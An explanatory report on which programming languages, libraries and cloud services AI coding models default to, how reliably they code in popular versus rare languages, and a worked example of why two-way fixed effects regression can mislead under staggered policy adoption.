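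The researchers picked the rivals by their growth in stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark that any user can add, so star counts measure attention and are weak evidence of merit. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that stars are an imperfect measure and suggest adding downloads and the number of projects that depend on a library. Polars does much the same work as pandas, and a research group whose members all read pandas code has a reason to stay with pandas. Some of the gap also arises because the training data of GPT-3.5-turbo ended in September 2021, when Polars was about a year old and little had been written about it.

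The averages don't show the large differences between models. Five of the eight models used Flask in every web-server response, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its responses and Flask in 39%. For distributed computing, Qwen-2.5-Coder always used Ray, while most of the others preferred Dask. For a database project, however, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of responses.

Popularity, as measured by stars, doesn't explain why the models preferred Dask to Ray and Celery, which both had more stars and were growing faster. Celery is also the oldest of the three, yet it appeared in only 0.4% of responses. One possible explanation is that Dask imitates the commands of pandas and NumPy, so data analysis tutorials may mention it more often than its stars suggest. Counting mentions in the training text could check this, but the study had no access to the models' data.

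### Python as the default language

To see which programming languages models choose, the researchers used six collections of tasks and removed any task that named a language. Each model used Python for between 90% and 97% of the tasks. Some of the collections probably favoured Python, since one came from Python questions on the help site Stack Overflow.

On AixBench, however, a collection built from comments on Java code, the models used Python in only 39% to 78% of tasks, and both Claude models used Java more often than Python. No task named Java, so something else in the descriptions must have made Java more likely. Bayes' rule predicts this kind of shift when a request resembles text about the rarer option.

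The researchers then tried five projects they considered poorly suited to Python: a web server for many simultaneous users, an application with a graphical interface, a low-latency trading platform, a library for parallel processing and a system-level command-line program. Python usually runs slower than compiled languages such as C++ and Rust, and its standard version has long run only one thread of Python code at a time. Even so, Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most-used in 8. None of the 4,000 responses used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

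The trading platform is the clearest case. Seven of the eight models used Python most often, although the request mentioned low latency. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 63% of its responses in Java and 30% in C++.

These choices are easier to defend than they appear from the totals alone. The prompts asked only for initial code, and people often sketch a program in Python before rewriting it in a faster language. The judgment that Python was unsuitable came from general arguments about the languages, not from timing the models' programs. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* also found that models tend to succeed more often in mainstream languages, so Python may have been the safer choice.

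Low temperature does not explain the pattern either. The researchers repeated the five projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and the most-used language stayed the same in all ten combinations of project and model. GPT-4o-mini, for example, used Python for 99% of the parallel-processing code at temperature 0 and 97% at 1.5.

Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on GitHub explains why the models prefer it. Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of the site should produce a more balanced mix of languages than the models did. They suspect that model developers add extra Python to the training data or encourage its use in post-training. Olmo 3's developers did weight their data toward Python.

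Exposure may still explain the default if it is measured by text that resembles the request, rather than by the total amount of code. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in such text. Most requests in the study were short descriptions in plain English, and the pages that put code after such a description may be mostly Python, even if GitHub as a whole is not. The researchers could not decide between these explanations without the training data.

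Some of the habit has survived in newer models. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five recent models as coding agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. When the agents had to use a language they knew less well, they sometimes wrote a prototype in Python first. This could add time and expense even though the final program was still in the required language.

### What models recommend and what they use

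Twist and colleagues found the mismatch between the languages that models recommended and the ones they used in their third experiment, which also covered libraries. For each project, the researchers averaged three of a model's ranked lists of recommendations and compared the result with what the model had used in its code.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of items in two rankings. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

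tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean little relation.

For the busy web server, GPT-4o-mini's average ranking put Go first, Rust second, JavaScript third and Python eighth. When it wrote the code, it used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a response can contain several languages.) Of the three possible pairs of these languages, only JavaScript and Python are in the same order by ranking and by use. The other two pairs are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

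The study's calculation includes all twelve languages that the model named, and ranks the nine unused ones as tied for last. Of the 66 pairs, 22 then agree, 8 disagree and 36 are ties. A version of the formula that allows for ties, called tau-b, gives

(22 − 8) / √(66 × 30) = 0.31

The result is now positive, even though the model almost never used the language it ranked first. It never used most of the languages it ranked low, and each unused one counts toward agreement.

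None of the 40 correlations for languages was statistically significant. The rankings had so few items that a moderate relationship could miss significance, so this is weak evidence that the recommendations and the code were unrelated. The first choices are easier to interpret, and they matched in only 7 of the 40 cases. For libraries, nine of the 40 correlations were significant, with values between 0.41 and 0.73. Five of the nine were for the web scraper, a program that collects data from web pages. The researchers suggest that programmers agree more on the standard tools for that job.

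This gap weakens the argument that models used Python because it was the best language for the project. If it was, they should also have ranked it high in their recommendations, but they usually ranked it low or left it out. However, recommending a language is a different task from writing code, and an expert might recommend Rust for a finished trading system and still write the first sketch in Python. The experiment would have been more decisive if the models had first recommended a language and then ignored that recommendation in the same conversation.

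### What coding agents import in real projects

A coding agent usually works in an existing project, where other people have chosen most of the tools. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* looked at 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Five coding agents wrote them, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, for projects with more than 100 stars. The data go up to November 2025, so they cover later systems than the eight models above.

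The agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests, but they added a library to the project's list of dependencies in only 1.3%. Most of the time, they probably used libraries the project already had.

Of the 1,914 Python pull requests that imported an external library, 812 imported pytest, a testing tool, making it the most common. NumPy appeared in 125, or about 7%, and pandas in 60. FastAPI appeared in 114, while Flask was not among the ten most common libraries, which each appeared in at least 52. In the earlier experiment, Flask had been almost ten times as common as FastAPI. The reversal could mean that newer models have caught up with current practice, or only that the maintainers of these projects had chosen FastAPI before the agent started work.

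The same problem affects the study's finding on variety. Its agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, compared with the 32 to 39 that each model used on BigCodeBench. But the pull requests came from 1,832 projects in four language groups, and so many projects would probably use a wide range of libraries whoever wrote the code. Even among newly added libraries, much of the variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire projects. The study doesn't compare the agents' changes with human changes to the same projects, so it can't separate the agents' preferences from the maintainers'.

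Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code open-ended requests in real projects 2,430 times without naming a tool. Overall, the agent most often wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool. For example, when asked to add feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users, it built a small system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial feature-flag service.

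Newer models wrote custom code more often. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up with 810 responses per model, the share of custom code rose from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Claude Fable 5. For caching (storing results for reuse), it rose from 0% to 57%. Amplifying presents the trend as holding within categories, but in forms and validation, for example, the share rose to 59% with Claude Opus 4.8 and then fell to 48% with Fable 5.

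If this trend extends to scientific code, counts of imported libraries will miss a growing part of what models choose. A model that writes its own regression function instead of importing a popular library may still use the popular method. Its function would lack the testing that a widely used package gets from its users.

### Whose services the code calls

Some programs rely on an online service for part of the work, such as turning speech into text. The choice of service can commit the user to a company and its prices. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote requests for 30 scenarios, each with at least five suitable services or libraries from different providers, and ran each request 20 times.

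They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists also use for income inequality. If n providers appear in the code for a scenario, and x₁ to xₙ are the number of times the model used each one, from least to most, then

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

G is 0 when a model uses every provider equally. Suppose there are four providers and a model uses them 10, 10, 10 and 70 times. The top of the fraction is −30 − 10 + 10 + 210 = 180, and the bottom is 4 × 100 = 400, so G is 0.45. If one provider gets all 100 uses, G is 0.75, the highest value possible with four providers. With more providers, the maximum is closer to 1.

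The median Gini index was 0.80, which the researchers take as a sign of strong preferences. This is less extreme than it looks, because the index counts every provider that any of the models used in that scenario. If the seven models together used 20 providers, a model that divided its choices equally among four of them would also score 0.80. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one company dominates.

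In speech recognition, more than 78% of the code used Google's service, and for DeepSeek-V2.5 the share was 98.6%. The average index was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for file storage and 0.66 for authentication, where choices were more even. Models also sometimes differed sharply on the same task. For email marketing, GPT-4o used SMTP, the standard protocol for sending email, in 80% of its code, while Llama 3.1 405B used it in 20%.

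The speech result may reflect the choice of a Python package more than a preference for Google. In an example from the paper, the code calls Google's service through `speech_recognition`, an open-source package that can send audio to several services. The prompts asked for "open-source services", which may have made models more likely to choose the package. If most of its tutorials use Google, a model that follows them will too, even if it has no general preference for the company.

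The researchers also gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's. The rate was highest for debugging and for translation from Python to Java. Translation may sometimes require a switch because the original library has no Java version. Models rarely switched services when they only had to add a feature or a test. Google was the most common replacement, at 15% of cases, but the replacements overall did not follow the preferences seen in the first experiment.

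### Market share and developers' own products

Models' choices of cloud provider only partly follow market share, which suggests that models don't simply copy what people use. *The Invisible Hand* compares the two. A 2024 industry report gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the seven models' cloud hosting code, Amazon's share was above 30%, but Azure's was only 2%.

Sharpening cannot easily explain this. Turning a ratio of 32 to 23 into 30 to 2 would require an exponent of about 8. With an exponent that large, every provider smaller than Amazon would nearly disappear, and Amazon would have most of the code that uses a cloud provider.

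The mismatch counts against the idea that models mirror current use, but much less against the idea that they favor what appears most often in their training data. A company's share of the cloud market is a poor guide to how many public Python examples mention its services, because large customers may pay for a service for years and never publish any code for it. Zhang and colleagues say they used market reports only because they had no access to the training data, and they suggest that data selection and training also play a part. Nobody has yet shown that Azure is as rare in the training text as it is in the models' code.

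In 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a suitable service, most models leaned toward Amazon, but Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in 8. Gemini's preference may have a different cause, since a developer that also sells online services might, deliberately or not, include more examples of its own products in the training data.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this with 13 newer models on 20 kinds of task. Their control group was three models (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast) whose developers had no known tie to the providers in the test. On average, these three used Google's services in 28.2% of their code. Gemini 2.5 Flash used them in 47.0%, or 18.8 percentage points more. Public popularity should influence all 13 models in roughly the same way, so it can't easily account for the difference.

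| Model | Its own provider | Share of single answers | Excess over controls, single answers | Excess over controls, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 47.0% | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | 27.7% | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 37.9% | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 11.8% | −13.8 | not tested |

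In single answers, six of the ten models with ties to a provider used that provider's services significantly more than the controls did. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services less than the controls did, and used Google's in 44.7% of its code. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google's services 41.7% of the time and IBM's only 3.2%. A tie to a provider can therefore strengthen a model's preference for that provider, but it did not make a rarely used service the default. The study can't establish what caused the excess because it measured only the models' code, not their training. The services in each task were comparable but not identical, so some differences may reflect how well each service fit the task.

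The excess was larger when the models worked as agents and built a project of ten files. This could be because they saw the whole project in advance and made consistent choices across it. To test this, Catal and colleagues had three of the models write all ten files in a single answer, without agent tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used Google's services in 43% of its code, compared with 79% as an agent, and Nova Pro's use of Amazon's services fell from 70% to 23%. GPT-5.4 Mini changed much less, from 44% to 38%.

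An early choice also tended to spread through the project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, 90% of the services in four later files were Google's, even though the tasks in those files did not depend on that choice. In comparable projects where a control model also started with Google, the figure was about 45%. The researchers then supplied the first file and varied its provider. The later files mostly used the same provider as the first, and did so more often when it was the model's own provider. Much of the spread therefore came from the code already in the project, so whoever writes the first file can influence which services appear in the rest.

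## How much better models write code in popular languages and tools

The best argument for defaulting to a popular method is that the model may code it more reliably. A right answer requires both a suitable method and correct code, so a less suitable method can still give more right answers if the model makes fewer mistakes with it.

Suppose the newer estimator answers the researcher's question 95% of the time when the code is correct, but the model codes it correctly only 60% of the time. For the old regression, the figures are 75% and 90%. If every coding mistake ruins the answer, the chances of a right answer are

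newer estimator: 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

old regression: 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%

With this model, the researcher is better off with the regression. If the model could code the newer estimator correctly 90% of the time, the newer estimator's chance would rise to 85.5% and it would be the better choice. The two methods tie when the model codes the newer one correctly 71% of the time. In general, the popular method is the better choice only when its advantage in coding outweighs its disadvantage in suitability. Here the newer estimator is 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 times as suitable, so the regression is better only if the model codes it correctly more than 1.27 times as often as the newer estimator.

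The choice of method also depends on whether coding mistakes are visible. Suppose every mistake stops the script with an error message, and the model then gets a second, independent try. This raises its chance of coding the newer estimator correctly to 84% and the regression to 99%. The chance of a right answer is then about 80% with the newer estimator and 74% with the regression, so the newer estimator is the better choice. If mistakes produce no message, nobody knows to try again, and the regression remains the better choice.

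### Nine programming languages

Most studies of coding reliability compare programming languages rather than statistical methods. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* used 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site that automatically marks programmers' solutions to short practice problems. The researchers asked five models, released between July 2024 and June 2025, to solve every problem in nine languages, and submitted each model's first answer to the site. For each language, the table shows the share of problems solved by each of three models and the number of GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

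| Language | GitHub projects | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% | 45.6% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.6% | 41.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.0% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
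| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

The large gap in scores separates Erlang and Racket from the other seven languages. Among those seven, scores follow popularity only loosely. Python came first for only one of the five models, DeepSeek-V3, and four of the five did better in Go than in C.

The researchers counted Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket as less popular and reported that DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.8 percentage points lower in them on average. But the scores in the table give a difference of 28 points, and only 2 if Erlang and Racket are left out. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 15 points lower in Go and Rust alone than in the popular languages.

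The gap also grew with difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy problems and 59% of the hard ones in Python, compared with 43% and 5% in Racket. A researcher who tries a model on a small example in a rare language could therefore overestimate the model's ability in that language.

### Could the submission format explain the lowest scores?

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 38 of the 3,011 problems in Erlang, and 2,824 of its answers failed to compile, meaning the computer could not turn them into a program it could run. The researchers conclude that the models had seen too little Erlang to learn its basic rules. That may be true, but a problem with the format could produce the same result.

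LeetCode's judge runs a function with a particular name and inputs, which the site gives programmers in starter code. The prompt printed in the paper includes each problem's title and description but no starter code, so a model could write a correct Erlang program and still fail because it gave the function another name.

The errors in popular languages fit this explanation. A wrong function name would typically stop a C++ or Java program from compiling, but in Python or JavaScript it would cause an error only when the program ran. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 744 compile errors in C++ and 739 in Java, and 726 runtime errors in Python and 781 in JavaScript. Each count is about a quarter of all the problems, which suggests a common cause. Models can probably guess the expected names more easily in languages with many published LeetCode solutions. If so, the Erlang scores partly measure how well a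 model knows LeetCode's conventions for Erlang.

The format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A missing function name should affect easy and hard problems about equally, but DeepSeek-V3 solved 49% of the easy Erlang problems and only 5% of the hard ones. Repeating the experiment with the starter code in the prompt would show how much of the gap remains.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of exposure either. The researchers had no counts from the models' training data, so they estimated exposure from GitHub project counts and a popularity index. Erlang has more than twice as many projects as Racket, yet four of the five models did worse in Erlang. Languages also differ in strictness. Rust's compiler rejects many programs because it can't confirm that they use memory safely, while a C compiler would accept similar programs. Memorized solutions may also have raised scores in popular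 languages, since a collection this large includes many problems that programmers have discussed online for years, mostly in those languages.

### Building whole applications

The same researchers tested web frameworks, collections of code for building websites and online services. They asked three AI coding tools, running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, to build 17 applications with each of six combinations of frameworks. A person passed every error message back to the tool without comment until the application worked or the tool reached a limit on attempts.

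Established combinations of web frameworks, such as React with Express, usually worked within three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five attempts or never worked. In eight other tasks, mainstream combinations typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones needed five to ten.

These results support the defence of popular defaults, because extra attempts take up a user's time. But the researchers did not compare the models with human programmers, who might also need more attempts with a young, thinly documented framework. Popularity does not fully explain the results, since Svelte and FastAPI each had about as many GitHub stars as Django, one of the frameworks that did well. The researchers also report that the models favoured Python and JavaScript where Go or Rust would have suited the task better. However, their published prompts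 specified the frameworks, so the trials measured ability, not preference. Their wider claim that better AI support will make popular tools even more popular needs evidence about what developers go on to adopt.

### The gap in better-controlled tests

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of function names. The benchmark uses the same contest problems in 12 languages, and every program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so a model doesn't have to guess which function name the judge will call. The main results cover problems published between February and May 2025, which reduces the chance that a model had already seen the solutions. The researchers ran 24 open models ten times each.

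The average score was 48% in Python and about 44% in Java and C++. Most other languages were between 33% and 39%, and Scala was last with less than 29%. The gap between languages varies by model.

| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
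| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B solved 70.5% of the problems in Rust, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 2.8%. Rust's popularity alone can't explain this gap, since it is the same for both models. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the Nemotron model had no explicit training in multiple programming languages. Its developers' choice of training data seems to have mattered more than how many people use Rust. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about equally well in all four languages.

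The format still caused some trouble. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added labels for data types, so a model that can write TypeScript must know most of JavaScript. The low JavaScript score probably reflects a detail such as how the programs read their input. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from the format. They also tested no commercial models and no models from after 2025.

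*PROBE* (2026) included commercial models and found that every model it tested did best in Python, followed by C++ and Java, then C, and worst in Rust. Rust was much further behind in small models than in large ones, so the argument for sticking to popular languages is weaker for the strongest models.

Even so, a model may lose little by using Python. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the instructions ruled out the original program's language, the agents overwhelmingly used Python, and their programs passed only modestly fewer tests. The tests checked behaviour, though, so a program could pass them and still be too slow for its purpose.

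### Code for statistics and econometrics

None of these comparisons includes R or Stata, a commercial statistics program that many economists use. R is popular among statisticians, but *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) classes it as a "low-resource" language, together with Racket. It counts about 981,000 GitHub projects in R, compared with 21.5 million in Python and 22,200 in Racket. By this measure, the amount of R code a model has seen could be much closer to the amount it has seen in a niche language than to the amount in Python. But the count covers all kinds of software, and R's share of statistical code must be much higher.

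Early chatbots could already help with a much rarer tool. Tarassow (2023), in *The potential of LLMs for coding with low-resource and domain-specific programming languages*, tested a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 on gretl, a free econometrics program with its own scripting language. GitHub had about 1,500 gretl files at the time, compared with 5.1 million for R. The chatbot wrote a function for measuring forecast errors with only minor syntax mistakes. It also identified a kernel regression, a method for fitting curves, in a function whose variables had single-letter names. Tarassow tried only a few examples and reported no success rate. He had also been giving the chatbot feedback on its gretl code, which may have improved its answers.

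Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*. They gave six major models 40 statistical and econometric tasks in Stata, R and Python. Some prompts contained only the task, while others added a related code example. The set-ups ranged from a chatbot that only wrote a script to an agent that could run the script, revise it and decide when it was finished.

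Success rose from 84% for the chatbot to 97% for the agent, and most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. The choice of language and the code example both mattered less for the agent, and the models differed less from one another. An agent that can run its code can learn from an error message what it didn't learn about a language like Stata in training. Part of the advantage of a popular language is therefore that the first draft is better, and an agent can largely make up for that part. The agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much as the chatbot's, and each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model.

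The 97% figure doesn't apply to all statistical work. *DARE* (2026) tested agents built on ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on statistical tasks in R. Without help, 682 of 1,000 runs were incorrect. When the agents had a search tool for R's statistical packages, the number fell to 378. The difference in failure rates between the two studies suggests that the tasks in *DARE* were much harder than the other study's or required less familiar functions. Models may still be so much less reliable with less familiar functions that defaulting to popular ones is justified, unless the model gets the right documentation.

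Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-implement the analyses in 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. Some of the estimates would still have led a reader to the opposite conclusion about the direction of an effect. The published analyses had already settled the choice of method, so a poor default method can't be the main reason for the differences.

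### Loud and silent failures

Galiani and colleagues separate silent failures, which give no error message, from loud ones, in which the script doesn't run or doesn't return every result. The agent removed almost all of the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones, so most of its remaining failures were silent.

By a rough estimate, most of the agent's 13-point gain came from fixing scripts that visibly didn't work. The agent failed 3% of the time, so if it removed half of the silent failures, the chatbot had silent failures in at most about 6% of its runs. The chatbot failed 16% of the time, so at least about 10% of its runs failed visibly. An agent's finished script is still less likely to be wrong than a chatbot's script that runs, but a researcher who rarely sees an error may stop checking.

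Running the code helps with failures that raise an error, because the error message often shows which line to look at. The agent changes the line and runs the script again. If the error disappears, the agent has direct evidence that the change worked.

A silent failure gives the agent less to work with than an error message does. Suppose a data file numbers the states from 1 to 50, and the agent wants the regression to include a separate constant for each state. If it forgets to specify that these numbers are labels, the software treats them as quantities, as if state 40 had forty times as much of something as state 1, and fits a single slope instead of separate constants. The script still runs and prints a table, but the estimate of the minimum wage's effect is wrong. A careful agent might notice that the table has one coefficient for the states instead of the expected 49. Clues like this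 may explain why agents catch some silent failures, but the agent has to know what to expect and check for it.

Documentation seems to help with both kinds of mistake. In *DARE*, wrong numerical or statistical results were the most common failure. The search tool reduced them by 42%, from 358 to 209, and reduced all other failures by 48%. The gap between these reductions is smaller than the one Galiani and colleagues found between loud and silent failures, perhaps because the search tool gave the agents information about the methods themselves, which error messages rarely do.

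Repeating a request doesn't reliably reveal a silent failure either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave models 50 software repair tasks, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a repair every time, but only 44% of its repairs worked. On 19 of the tasks, all five attempts failed. The failed repairs on such tasks tended to be similar because the model kept misreading the problem in the same way. If models also repeat their statistical mistakes, a researcher could get the same wrong estimate from all five runs of an analysis.

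### Why a wrong choice of method raises no error

A poor choice of method is even harder to detect, because the code can be entirely correct. If a model uses the old regression where the newer estimator is needed, an agent may find no faulty line in the script, and a programmer who checks it against a textbook description of the regression would find that it is right.

The standard way to test code has the same limitation. Marking a returned value as right or wrong requires a reference value, and someone has to choose a method to calculate it. If they choose the old regression, a script that also uses it will pass. The 97% success rate therefore measures how often agents completed those tasks correctly, not how often they would choose a suitable method if the request left the choice open.

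Better coding also weakens the case for defaulting to the popular method. Suppose an agent raises the coding rate to 97% for both methods in the earlier calculation. The newer estimator then gives a right answer 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the old regression. An agent that still uses the regression out of habit would be wrong in about 27% of cases, including about 24% where the code is correct but the method gives the wrong answer. To find these errors, a researcher has to check whether the method's assumptions hold, or test the method on simulated data with a known true effect.

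## An econometric example: a policy adopted at different dates

For decades, economists used the old regression in the earlier minimum-wage examples to study policies that began at different dates in different places. Around 2018, econometricians showed that it can give a negative estimate even when the policy's effect is positive everywhere, and they published alternatives, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. The case is a good test of popularity bias because economists know fairly precisely when the regression gives wrong estimates.

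### Difference-in-differences

The regression and its alternatives are all forms of difference-in-differences, the subtraction used earlier as an example of an estimator. If employment rises by 3 points in a state that raised its minimum wage and by 1 point in a state that did not, the estimated effect is 2 points. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the states and anything that affected both equally, such as a national boom.

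The estimate is right only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both states without the policy. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't check it directly, because they can't observe what would have happened in the first state without the higher wage. They can check whether employment changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, but not proven.

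With many states and years, the usual tool has been a two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is employment in state i and year t. Each state has its own constant, α, and each year its own, λ. D is 1 once the state has raised its wage and 0 before, and ε is an error term. The coefficient β is the estimated effect. With two states and two years, β equals the subtraction above, so it was natural to assume that β meant much the same thing in larger datasets. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, found that 20% of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used this kind of regression to estimate an effect.

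### Positive effects and a negative estimate

A small example from the same paper shows what can go wrong under staggered adoption, when a policy reaches different units at different dates. Unit E adopts early, in period 2, and unit L adopts late, in period 3. Without the policy, both would have an outcome of zero in every period, so parallel trends holds exactly and every outcome after adoption equals the policy's effect.

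| Unit | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three effects are 1, 4 and 1, and their mean is 2. To find the TWFE estimate, first calculate how far D is from what the unit and period constants would predict. In a table like this one, with no missing cells, that residual is D minus the unit's average D, minus the period's average D, plus the overall average:

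E in period 2: 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3

E in period 3: 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6

L in period 3: 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6

The weight on each effect is its residual divided by the sum of the squared residuals over all six cells, which is 1/3. The weights are therefore 1, −1/2 and 1/2, and the estimate is

β = (1 × 1) − (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 1) = −0.5

The weight is negative because the constants predict a D of 7/6 for E in period 3, and D can't exceed 1. More generally, negative weights are most likely for units that adopted early and for periods when most units have adopted.

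*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) explains the result differently, by showing that the TWFE estimate is a weighted average of every comparison in the data between two groups over two periods. This example has two such comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, E's outcome rises by 1 and L's doesn't change, which gives 1. Between periods 2 and 3, L's outcome rises by 1 and E's rises by 3, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. Their equally weighted average is −0.5.

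The second comparison uses E as the control group even though E already has the policy, which economists call a forbidden comparison. E's outcome rose by 3 only because the policy's effect grew, but the subtraction treats that rise as the trend L would have followed without the policy.

Effects that change over time cause the problem. If E's effect had been 4 in both periods, the same weights would give 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which lies between the effects of 4 and 1. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of this research, notes that TWFE gives a proper weighted average under staggered adoption if effects differ between groups but stay constant over time. It adds that constant effects are often implausible. For example, employers may take years to adjust to a higher minimum wage.

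The weights depend only on the adoption dates, so a researcher can calculate them before looking at any outcomes. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also propose a measure of how fragile the estimate is. It is the absolute value of the estimate divided by the standard deviation of the weights, after each weight is multiplied by the number of treated cells so that equal weights would all be 1. Here that is 0.5/1.87, or about 0.27. The true average effect could be zero if the individual effects had a standard deviation of only 0.27, and their actual standard deviation is 1.41.

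### Adding a unit that never adopts the policy

Now add unit N, which never adopts the policy and has an outcome of zero throughout. The residuals for the three treated cells become 1/3, 0 and 1/3, and the squared residuals over all nine cells add up to 2/3. The weights are now 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so

β = (1/2 × 1) + (0 × 4) + (1/2 × 1) = 1

None of the weights is negative, but the estimate is only half the mean effect of 2 because the largest effect gets zero weight. More units like N would reduce the gap. With eight of them, TWFE gives about 1.62, and as their number grows, the estimate approaches 1.75.

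Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, take a different approach. They first define the quantities they want, which they call group-time average treatment effects. ATT(g, t) is the average effect in period t on the units that first adopted the policy in period g. When no other characteristics need adjustment,

ATT(g, t) = (change from g − 1 to t in group g) − (change from g − 1 to t in units without the policy)

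Using N for comparison gives all three effects:

E in period 2: (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1

E in period 3: (4 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 4

L in period 3: (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1

Without N, this method can recover only the first effect, using L as the comparison before L adopts the policy. By period 3 no untreated unit remains, so the method gives no estimate for that period rather than making a forbidden comparison.

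Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess developed another alternative, called imputation. It estimates the unit and period constants from untreated observations only, then uses those constants to predict what each treated unit's outcome would have been without the policy. In the example with N, every prediction is zero, and subtracting the predictions from the actual outcomes again gives 1, 4 and 1.

### Several correct averages

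Researchers usually want one number, and there are several reasonable ways to average the three effects.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All treated cells equally | (1 + 4 + 1)/3 | 2 |
| Each unit's mean effect, then the mean across units | (2.5 + 1)/2 | 1.75 |
| Mean effect at each time since adoption, then the mean of those | (1 + 4)/2 | 2.5 |
| First period after adoption only | (1 + 1)/2 | 1 |

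De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's own estimator targets the quantity in the last row. The TWFE estimate equals this quantity in the example with N, so the regression happens to give the right immediate effect there. A researcher who took that estimate for the average effect over the whole period would be off by half, so it helps to state the target quantity before choosing an estimator.

### The minimum wage again

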